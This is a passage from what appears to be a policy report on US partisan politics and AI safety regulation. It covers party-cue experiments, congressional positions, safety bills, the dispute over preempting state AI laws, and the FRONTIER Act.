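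Party cues can also affect what people think is true, which matters after an AI accident, when companies, officials and politicians may give conflicting accounts. Vaccines offer a comparison, because Democrats and Republicans grew much further apart on them during the 2010s. Republicans might have moved because they were more easily misled, or because the politicians they trusted sent them different messages.

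*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, tested both explanations with an unfamiliar vaccine. People read ordinary information about it, misinformation, or misinformation followed by a correction from either Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation made people think the vaccine was more harmful, with no significant difference between the parties. A correction reduced that belief only when it came from leaders of the reader's own party, and these corrections worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans.

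The experiment therefore supports party messages over gullibility as the cause of the vaccine divide. It also gives some support to the fourth link in the argument about AI, that people will rely on their party to interpret a disaster. If Democratic leaders were the only politicians explaining how an AI system had caused harm, many Republicans might not believe them, and a Republican committee chair could persuade more of them with the same account.

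A correction from the other party failed to reassure people, but that doesn't show that it caused a backlash. If Republicans merely ignore Democratic warnings about AI, those warnings do advocates little harm.

### Political messages about AI without a party

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested political messages about AI itself. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their plan before collecting the data, but their discussion paper has not been peer-reviewed. In October and early November 2024, just before the US presidential election, they surveyed 11,418 adults, 3,979 of them in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy.

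A control group read no message. Everyone else read one of three short statements by an imaginary politician:

- **Optimistic:** AI and automation will raise productivity and create jobs, so the government should promote them.
- **Pessimistic:** They will destroy jobs, lower wages and enrich "tech tycoons," so the government should protect workers.
- **Balanced:** The effects are uncertain, so the government should promote the technology and also protect workers.

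Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three real petitions on Change.org that made the same arguments. In the control group, 64 percent wanted intervention and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each statement changed those shares, in percentage points. The figures with an asterisk could easily be due to chance.

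| Statement | Wanted intervention, all countries | Wanted intervention, US | Willing to sign, all countries | Willing to sign, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −5.7 | −3.0 | −5.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +2.8* | −3.5 | −5.1 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +6.3 | +0.8* | +2.4* |

Battiston and colleagues found that people were less willing to sign a petition after reading a politician's optimistic or balanced statement about AI, but not after reading a pessimistic one. They describe this effect as politicizing AI reducing mobilization. In the United States, the optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 5.2 points and the balanced statement by 4.4. One explanation is that hearing about AI's benefits reassured people who would otherwise have protested. Willingness to sign did not drop significantly in Germany or Italy when each was analyzed alone, though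 the researchers found no significant difference between the countries.

A campaign for AI limits would sound most like the pessimistic statement, which increased Americans' demand for intervention by 6 points without making them less willing to act. The experiment therefore gives such a campaign little reason to avoid speaking publicly. But all three statements were about jobs, and a warning about losing control of AI might have a different effect.

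Battiston and colleagues also conclude that political messages about AI reduce polarization. Their measure of polarization is four times the share of people on the optimistic side times the share on the pessimistic side, so it is 1 if half the people are on each side and 0 if one side is empty. It fell after people read the optimistic or balanced statement and rose very slightly after they read the pessimistic one.

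That index doesn't capture partisan sorting. Optimists and pessimists could each make up a third of the public and be spread evenly across the parties. If all the optimists then became Republicans and all the pessimists became Democrats, the index would stay the same, but the gap between the parties would become very large.

Two other results suggest that AI had not become an identity issue by late 2024. People on the left and the right did not differ significantly in how they reacted to the statements. The statements also tended to move people away from their earlier beliefs. For example, optimists became more worried about jobs after reading the pessimistic statement, and pessimists became less worried after reading the optimistic one. If AI had been an identity issue, more of them would probably have rejected a message from the other side. No statement mentioned a party, though, so the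 experiment can't show how people would react if they knew the pessimistic statement came from a Democrat.

The researchers think their findings help explain why party leaders had said so little about AI, since most voters held moderate views and leaders had little to gain from taking an extreme one. Judging by the November 2026 exit poll, candidates had more reason to raise the subject two years later.

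### What a single survey leaves out

In most of these experiments people read one message and answered immediately, whereas in politics they hear the same message many times, along with replies to it. Repetition could make a cue's effect larger than surveys show, while a good reply could cancel it. The weak effects Skytte found with real news stories suggest that experiments may exaggerate the effect of a cue when they state a leader's position in one clear sentence.

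The effects may also fade. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again and found no lasting difference between the groups in the policies they wanted. Trump had won an election in the meantime, and the German government had fallen, so people had heard a lot of other political news. A party that wanted to change opinion on AI would probably have to keep repeating its position, as the NRA did on guns. In the same follow-up, a quarter of the participants said they had looked for a political leader's position on AI or automation, so they could pick up a cue even if their party did little to spread one.

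People's actions are harder to change than their stated intentions. About 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 percent, or roughly 320 people, signed one on the website. The researchers could not tell which statement each signer had read, so the table shows effects only on intentions. A senator worried about losing votes over AI has more reason to care about how many people signed than how many said they would.

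Opinions can also change with no politician involved. Battiston and colleagues cite an unpublished experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of an AI system doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. As more people see AI do parts of their jobs, they may rely less on politicians when forming opinions about rules that protect workers. They are less likely to experience a catastrophic AI accident directly.

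### How to test cues on an AI safety rule

None of the experiments above put Trump's name or a party's name on an AI safety rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a trial registered in August, asks 600 to 800 people to think about their economic identity, their cultural identity or neither, and then to divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different economic and social problems. It could show that thinking about one of these identities changes how people judge AI, but not whether people follow their party.

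A direct test would describe one specific rule, such as an outside audit before a frontier model's release, and randomly assign people to one of six versions:

| What people read about the audit rule | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who supports it | Opinion without an added cue |
| Democratic leaders support it | Whether Republicans turn against a Democratic proposal |
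| Trump opposes it | Whether Republicans follow him |
| Democratic leaders support it and Trump opposes it | Opinion in an ordinary party fight |
| Democratic leaders and Hawley support it and Trump opposes it | Whether a Republican dissenter can win voters back |
| Trump supports it | How much his approval could add |

Researchers would ask beforehand how much people cared about AI and how closely they followed politics. They would also run the same versions on a gun proposal, such as background checks for private sales, to see whether cues affect opinions more on an issue where voters have not yet sorted by party. A second survey a few months later would show whether the effects had lasted.

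Such a test would need about 1,500 Republicans for each version, or 9,000 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point change in Republican support. Detecting a 10-point change would take about a quarter as many.

The results would also help advocates choose between a bipartisan and a partisan strategy. A backlash against Democrats would be a good reason to put Republican sponsors first, while loyalty to Trump would be a reason to lobby him or wait for his successor. If Republican support barely moved in any version, voters' agreement on AI safety would be more durable than the precedent of gun control suggests.

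The experiment would be harder to run now than in 2024, because many people already know that Trump resists AI regulation. Republicans who read nothing about him might still have his view in mind, so adding his name would seem to have little effect even if he had already changed their opinions. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing a narrow rule on which he has said nothing, but they should not invent a position for him. Because he signed the September accord, they might be able to truthfully present him as supporting some safeguards and opposing others.

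## Where elected officials stand

In 2024, the leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives gave voters similar cues about AI. That February, the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each picked 12 members for a joint task force. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, chaired it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Johnson said Congress had to understand "what guardrails may be needed", according to FedScoop's *House leaders announce new, bipartisan AI task force*. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, called AI "a bright spot of good faith cooperation between the parties".

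The task force published a 253-page report that December with 85 recommendations, and Beyer later told NOTUS that all 24 members had backed them. Both leaders praised the work in a release from the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). But endorsing recommendations carried little political risk for the members, since nobody had to vote on a bill.

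Congress then passed very little. In March 2026 Beyer said the Take It Down Act was the main exception, and he guessed that perhaps 25 of some 430 House members were seriously following AI policy. MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action* also reports that he doubted Congress could agree on a national framework, because it had failed on climate change, immigration and Social Security. Some of the inaction on AI is therefore due to Congress's difficulty passing major laws on any subject.

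By September 2026, Johnson and Jeffries were publicly taking opposite positions on AI regulation. Johnson said AI developers "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" and warned that a moratorium would end the country's lead over China. Jeffries wanted "decisive congressional action immediately". In Carmines and Stimson's account, opposing signals from party leaders are the first step in how an issue comes to divide the parties. But the leaders differed less in their actions than in their statements. According to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), leaders of both parties had shown little interest in the bipartisan proposals. Republicans could not agree among themselves, and Democrats seemed content to wait for the majority they expected to win. Roll Call reported that a leading House Democrat had already undercut Obernolte's bipartisan draft in June.

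### State and local officials

State legislators had begun to divide over AI before the task force met. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examines more than 1,700 votes that individual legislators cast in 32 roll calls on AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Legislators showed little party unity in the early votes, but by 2022 the average AI vote divided Democrats and Republicans more than the average state legislative vote overall.

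Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protect consumers, such as a ban on discriminatory algorithms in insurance. Parinandi and colleagues found no clear party pattern on bills meant to develop the economy, such as those setting up programs to promote AI. States under Democratic control were also more likely to adopt AI laws.

Thirty-two roll calls over four years average only eight a year, so a few contentious bills could account for much of the rise. Over the whole period, AI votes were more partisan than other votes in some statistical models but not in others. The study also covers some of the Colorado and Illinois laws that Jacobson and her colleagues examined, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence of growing conflict. Later bills suggest that the pattern continued. Tech Policy Press's *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, which draws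 on legislation from 43 states in 2023 and 2024, describes Republicans as favoring minimal regulation and economic growth, and Democrats as favoring early regulation with ethical safeguards.

Local officials' views moved closer together at about the same time. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of random samples of elected county, municipal and township officials, with 524 responses in 2022 and 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

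| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Party gap | 32 points | 16 points |

The gap in 2022 was close to the 29 points that separated state legislators on formal regulation that winter, and it halved within a year. With samples of this size, the change in the gap could be off by about 11 points either way by chance, so the parties probably did move closer. The share of officials expecting AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35 to 55 percent. However, the surveys used separate samples, and Hatz and colleagues could not rule out causes other than ChatGPT.

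These results predate Trump's second term and the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws. They show that Republican officials can quickly come to favor regulation when AI suddenly becomes more visible, but not whether they would do so while a Republican president argues against it. More than half of the local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and people in that position are likely to rely on party cues.

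Democrats and Republicans in local government had similar expectations about most of AI's harms and benefits, but Democrats gave more support to a wide range of policies, including rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. The survey of state legislators in 2021–22 and Annenberg's polls of voters in 2026 found much the same pattern.

### What members of Congress say

Mathur's database for NOTUS, from June 2026, is the broadest recent attempt to sort members of Congress by their views on AI.

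| Members she could classify | Generally positive toward AI | Generally critical of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans (118) | Nearly 70% | Under 15% |
| Democrats (134) | Under 15% | Nearly 60% |

The rest, including at least a quarter of the Democrats, had mixed views. Congress therefore looks less divided over AI than the House was in its 2022 vote on assault weapons, though a journalist's labels are a much weaker measure than a vote.

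Mathur could classify fewer than half of the 535 members of Congress. The others had said little, and many may have no firm view, so Congress as a whole is probably less divided than the table suggests. She then emailed the members to ask whether they agreed with how she had classified them. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements.

About a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" as a result. Representative Dave Min of California, for example, had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if politicians did not prepare for AI. When Mathur contacted him, he sent a milder statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". Without these changes, close to 70 percent of the Democrats would have counted as critical, making them a mirror image of the Republicans. The result is only a rough guide, since it moved 9 points after some calls from press offices.

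However, the complaints suggest that opposing AI was not yet a mark of loyalty among Democrats in Congress. Democratic offices worried about looking hostile to AI, and the only Republican office that objected also wanted its member to look more favorable. The offices may also have been thinking of donors, since the AI industry was spending heavily on the elections. The security incidents and the election that followed could have changed this, and nobody seems to have repeated the exercise.

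The database's main limitation is that it measures attitudes toward AI, not toward safety rules. Beyer calls himself an "AI optimist" but has become one of the House's most active supporters of safety legislation. Mathur counted an article by Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, as positive about AI because it argued for easier permits for AI infrastructure, but someone could want both faster permits for power lines and outside audits of frontier models. She also counted sponsoring a bill for more safeguards as critical of AI, so the database cannot separate dislike of AI from support for rules.

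Many of the criticisms she quotes are also unrelated to catastrophic accidents. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, complained about concentrated wealth, chatbots that say dangerous things to children, and the cost of data centers. A member with those concerns might not make frontier safety a priority.

Her interviews are more informative about regulation. Representative Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, said that Democrats wanted "a heavier hand" and that he wanted a more permissive approach. No Republican told her AI should be entirely unregulated. Members of both parties also thought Trump mattered a great deal. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said the president's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress", while Vince Fong, a California Republican, called Trump's leadership "critical". If they are right, Republican members are taking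 their cue from Trump, as Republican voters did in Barber and Pope's experiments, and some might accept safety rules if he did.

### What members vote for and sponsor

Votes in Congress so far reveal little about where elected officials stand on AI safety. Both parties voted almost unanimously in the 409–2 House vote for the Take It Down Act and the 99–1 Senate vote against blocking state AI laws. No comprehensive frontier safety bill has reached a final vote in either chamber. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September, "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

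The next best evidence is who sponsors safety bills. Sponsoring a bill publicly commits a member to a particular text, so it is more specific than a statement about AI. It also carries little risk, because a member can sponsor a bill that will never get a vote. The table lists the leading sponsors of five bills, some of which have other supporters.

| Bill | Main provision | Leading sponsors |
|---|---|---|
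| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligent AI and pauses advanced development | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Requires companies to be able to shut down their AI systems | Lieu (Democrat) |
| AI LEAD Act | Lets people sue developers over harmful AI products | Durbin (Democrat), Hawley (Republican) |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Requires public reports on training data and algorithms | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Lawler (Republican) |
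| FRONTIER Act | Requires incident reports and outside audits | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* goes furthest. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who sits with the Democrats, introduced it in September 2026 with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "match" makes the ban broad, because it would cover a system only as capable as a person. A new cabinet department would have to write safety rules before advanced development could resume, and individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*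 (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Congress that had not agreed on much weaker rules.

Bipartisan support for this kind of bill is not yet clear. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says such support is emerging for mandatory kill switches and bans on superintelligence. But it names only Sanders and Democrats as backers of Sanders' bill, and only Lieu as a backer of the AI Kill Switch Act. The ban's named sponsors come from the left of the Democratic Party and do not represent all of it. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, a more moderate Democrat, proposes having a federal standards agency test and verify AI models.

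Lawmakers from both parties have proposed emergency federal powers over AI, so the idea need not be partisan. Lieu's bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI system shut down after certain catastrophic incidents, and Obernolte's would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a frontier model in an emergency. Support may depend on a bill's other provisions. Obernolte's would also override some state laws, as many Republicans want, and his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, may now go ahead without him.

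Liability has also attracted at least one Republican, Hawley, who sponsors the AI LEAD Act and, with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, a similar bill on hacking by AI agents. Liability may appeal to conservatives who distrust new federal agencies, because it relies on existing courts and doesn't require anyone to get a license in advance. But Hawley is one of the AI industry's best-known critics, so his support is weak evidence of what other Republicans would accept.

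Disclosure has more varied support. In September 2026, Beyer and nine other representatives wrote to Johnson and Jeffries asking the House to "immediately take up" bills on AI oversight, security and transparency. The bills included the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. Three of the ten representatives were Republicans: Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. The letter was dated the day after Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", as FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* notes, so the three were publicly disagreeing with him.

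Federal sponsorship mostly fits the earlier pattern in the states, where Republicans accepted disclosure more readily than reporting duties or new regulators. Bans, pauses and a new department have drawn sponsors from the left, while disclosure has drawn sponsors from both parties. Audits and incident reporting are the exception, since Obernolte, a Republican, put both in his bill. Liccardo says large AI developers as well as safety advocates support audits and disclosure. That support may make both easier for Republicans to accept, but one Republican author and a few cosponsors don't show that the party would vote for the bill.

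### AI bills that avoid the safety dispute

Members of both parties cooperate most easily on AI bills that require little of frontier developers. Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft in June 2026 that covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, teacher training and workforce programs as well as safety. They split it up because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight committees. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, Saxena reports, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. The safety provisions went to a different committee, and Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing. If the House passed only the research and education bills, members could claim a bipartisan success on AI without deciding anything about severe accidents.

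Competition with China also unites members who disagree over regulation. In November 2026, Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding restrictions on AI chips to the annual defense bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Trump administration had approved some chip sales to Chinese buyers, so Republicans who back the restrictions are showing some independence from the president. But being tougher on China is a conservative position, and Barber and Pope's results suggest that Republicans find it easier to resist him on those grounds than over business regulation.

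The partisan pattern on data centers is mixed. Democrats have sponsored bills to make them disclose their energy and water use or pay the full cost of the power they need. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a broader energy bill from a group that included Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican. One provision would tell federal regulators to protect electricity customers from costs that data centers create. Neither party had 73 seats, so members of both must have voted to advance the bill. But some may have cared only about its changes to energy permits, so the vote is weak evidence that the parties agree on data centers.

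Bipartisan bills on AI and jobs mostly call for studying the problem. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, worked with Warner on a bill for a commission that would recommend ways to help workers as AI changes the job market. A commission lets the parties agree that AI may disrupt employment without yet deciding who should pay for it.

### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On November 19, 2026, representatives from both parties launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which they describe as the first congressional caucus devoted to AI safety. A caucus is an informal group that can't pass bills or force votes. This one plans to endorse bipartisan legislation, write its own proposals, and bring in developers and outside experts to brief members after serious AI incidents. Its co-chairs are Beyer, California Democrat George Whitesides, and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran.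 Moran said AI "should not be a partisan issue".

*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 founding members in addition to the co-chairs, for a total of 21 Democrats and eight Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considers the number of Republicans notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. The eight are only about 4 percent of House Republicans, while about 10 percent of House Democrats joined, and they are fewer than the 14 House Republicans who voted for the 2022 gun law. But joining a new caucus takes more initiative than voting for a bill, and some Republicans who stayed out might support a modest safety law.

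Six of the 12 Democrats on the bipartisan 2024 task force joined the caucus, but only two of the 12 Republicans did, Obernolte and Ben Cline of Virginia. Some task force members had left Congress by then. Three of the caucus's other Republicans represent Utah, a conservative state that has passed its own AI rules.

The caucus does not require members to agree on a policy. At the launch, Whitesides called the choice between "doing nothing and banning AI altogether" a false one. Yet Casar and Ro Khanna, who both sponsor the superintelligence ban, are founding members, and so is Obernolte. To keep them all, the caucus may have to limit itself to proposals such as incident reporting. That would fit its promise of "targeted" measures but could disappoint Democrats who want much more. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan in November, has already proposed banning superintelligence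 and creating an independent safety agency.

Republican votes will matter even though Democrats won large majorities. Lau and colleagues give Democrats a 56 to 44 majority in the new Senate and at least 259 House seats. If every Democrat supported a safety bill, it would still need four Senate Republicans to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it and every member voted, supporters would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House to override him. The caucus's eight founding Republicans would make up about a quarter of those 31, if all eight were still in office and willing to vote against the president.

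## Federal deregulation and the fight over state AI laws

Trump and Republican leaders in Congress tried repeatedly in 2025 and 2026 to override state AI laws, and other Republicans helped stop them. Their dispute is a good test of whether the parties oppose each other on AI regulation or are each split between Washington and the states. The dispute also matters for safety because California, New York and Illinois impose the country's main legal duties on frontier developers.

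### How preemption works

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above any state law that conflicts with it, according to a Congressional Research Service primer reposted on ManufacturedHomeProNews. Congress can state in a statute which state laws it overrides, which is called express preemption. Courts can also infer preemption when nobody could obey both the state and federal laws, when the state law obstructs the federal one, or when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state law.

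The AI bills in Congress rely on different kinds of preemption. In June 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasted bills that openly call for one national standard with a softer bill from Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, which would have federal agencies develop voluntary best practices. The foundation thinks this bill could override state AI laws by implication. That seems doubtful, because voluntary advice is weak evidence that Congress meant to leave the states no room.

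An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, so it cannot void a state law by itself. A president can tell the Justice Department to sue a state, but the department must persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. A president can also withhold grants, but only as far as Congress has allowed. People on both sides of the dispute accept this. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC and opposes preemption, made the point in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, said authority ultimately lies with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

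If Congress does act, the effect on stricter state laws depends on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. Suppose a federal law required frontier developers to have an outside audit once a year, while one state required an audit every six months. Developers would still need two audits a year in that state if the federal law were a floor, but only one if it were a ceiling. In states with no audit law, the annual requirement would apply either way.

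### Biden's order and the 99–1 vote

Trump began deregulating AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, when he revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and revoking it needed no vote in Congress. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, so the parties were clearly opposed on this step.

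Blocking state laws required an act of Congress. In May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state and local AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate, arguing that state regulation would impede the market's growth. Butler writes that the Senate version would have taken funding from states that enforced such laws. Senators cannot filibuster this kind of budget bill, so the 53 Republicans could have passed the moratorium without Democratic votes.

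On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the amendment, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

Some Republicans turned against it because they thought it took away a power that belonged to the states. It also threatened laws that Republican states had passed. Tennessee had protected singers' voices from AI imitation in 2024, and Texas had just enacted a general AI law. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators had condemned the proposal, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Blackburn also worried about children and artists. She briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions to protect both, then withdrew her support because she thought it still protected technology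 companies too much.

None of these objections was about catastrophic accidents, so Republicans who voted against the moratorium because they wanted to protect country singers were not endorsing audits for frontier developers.

The vote also makes the opposition look broader than it was. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was clearly going to fail, and in September he said the idea was "not at all dead". The 99–1 result does show that Republican leaders could not keep their party united, even though they needed no votes from outside it.

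### The defense bill and Trump's executive order

In November 2025, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders wanted to revive a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws by adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump backed him the next day. He argued that China would overtake the United States if companies had to follow 50 sets of rules, and complained that some states were trying to write "woke" ideas into AI models.

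Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal a "poison pill". Quinlan found that civil rights, consumer and child safety groups opposed it, as did states' rights groups. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights advocate, noted that neither John Thune, the Senate majority leader, nor Speaker Johnson had done much to promote it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this second attempt also failed. Congress passed the defense bill in December with provisions on how the military assesses and uses AI, but without the moratorium.

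Trump then used his existing powers, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states that had them. That money comes from a $42.5 billion program to extend high-speed internet, and the threat covered only the part of a state's grant left after it has paid for building networks. The order also directed other agencies to look for further grants they could withhold.

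The objections again came from both parties. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said "an executive order can't block states" and promised Florida would keep regulating AI. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, also attacked the administration, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). David Sacks, then Trump's top AI adviser, tried to calm critics by saying the administration would leave state child safety laws alone.

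In Congress the response followed party lines more closely. LegisLetter, a site that tracks bills, lists a House bill from Beyer, with 34 cosponsors, to cancel the order and a Senate bill from Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, to stop agencies from spending money on it. Republican bills such as Representative Michael Baumgartner's would instead have put a single national standard into law.

This kind of pressure may have helped weaken Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC said the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband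 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it, so they might have weakened it without the lawsuits.

### The administration's proposals in 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for the federal law it wanted. In it, the administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and opposed creating a new federal agency to regulate AI. Under the framework, states could still enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and make their own zoning decisions about data centers. The administration also called for new protections for children, artists and electricity customers.

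Those protections answered many of the Republican objections from the year before. Blackburn's own bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, went further. It combined preemption with safeguards for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", a slogan coined by the conservative activist Mike Davis (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Blackburn, who had defeated the moratorium, was now willing to override some state laws in return for such protections. So at least part of the Republican resistance was open to bargaining, as Saunders would expect in a dispute over interests.

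Trump also added a little oversight. In early June he signed an order on AI and cybersecurity under which federal agencies would review new frontier models before release if the developers agreed. This restored a small part of the government's role under Biden's order, but made it voluntary.

Blackburn and the White House were negotiating over legislation that month. She wanted the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, age checks, and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. In exchange, Congress would override some state AI laws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) doubted that the deal could be finished before the August recess of an election year. By late November, none of the administration's efforts had produced a statute.

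The administration next acted through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, federal law would implicitly override a state law like Colorado's AI Act where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. An agency can override state law with a regulation if Congress has given it that power, but a policy statement only announces how the agency reads existing law, and a court could disagree. Trump had removed the commission's two Democrats in 2025, so the unanimous vote doesn't show that the parties agree.

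### The FRONTIER Act

The bipartisan alternative began on June 4, 2026, with Obernolte and Trahan's draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, helped persuade her.

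The draft would have made large frontier developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to audits. They would also have had to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government to judge whether a developer is controlling catastrophic risks well enough. In return, for three years, Congress would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

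The draft's effect on the three state frontier laws was unclear. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, said the draft would "federalize" them, making their main duties national, with state attorneys general helping to enforce them. It said the draft would preempt a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the text made no distinction between the two.

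Critics attacked the draft at once. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said it would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling", and ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed overriding the states. Software industry groups supported the draft, but few other Democrats appear to have done so. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Lieu, said the draft could not even serve as a basis for discussion. The White House also had reservations because it was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's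 inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23 with the same four colleagues.

| Provision | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Those aimed specifically at AI development | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports |
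| End of preemption | After three years | No end date |
| Compliance audits | Every six months | Every year |
| Main overseer | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

The July bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on richer companies. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks. Large developers would also need a safety plan and an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a verification organization to assess it continuously.

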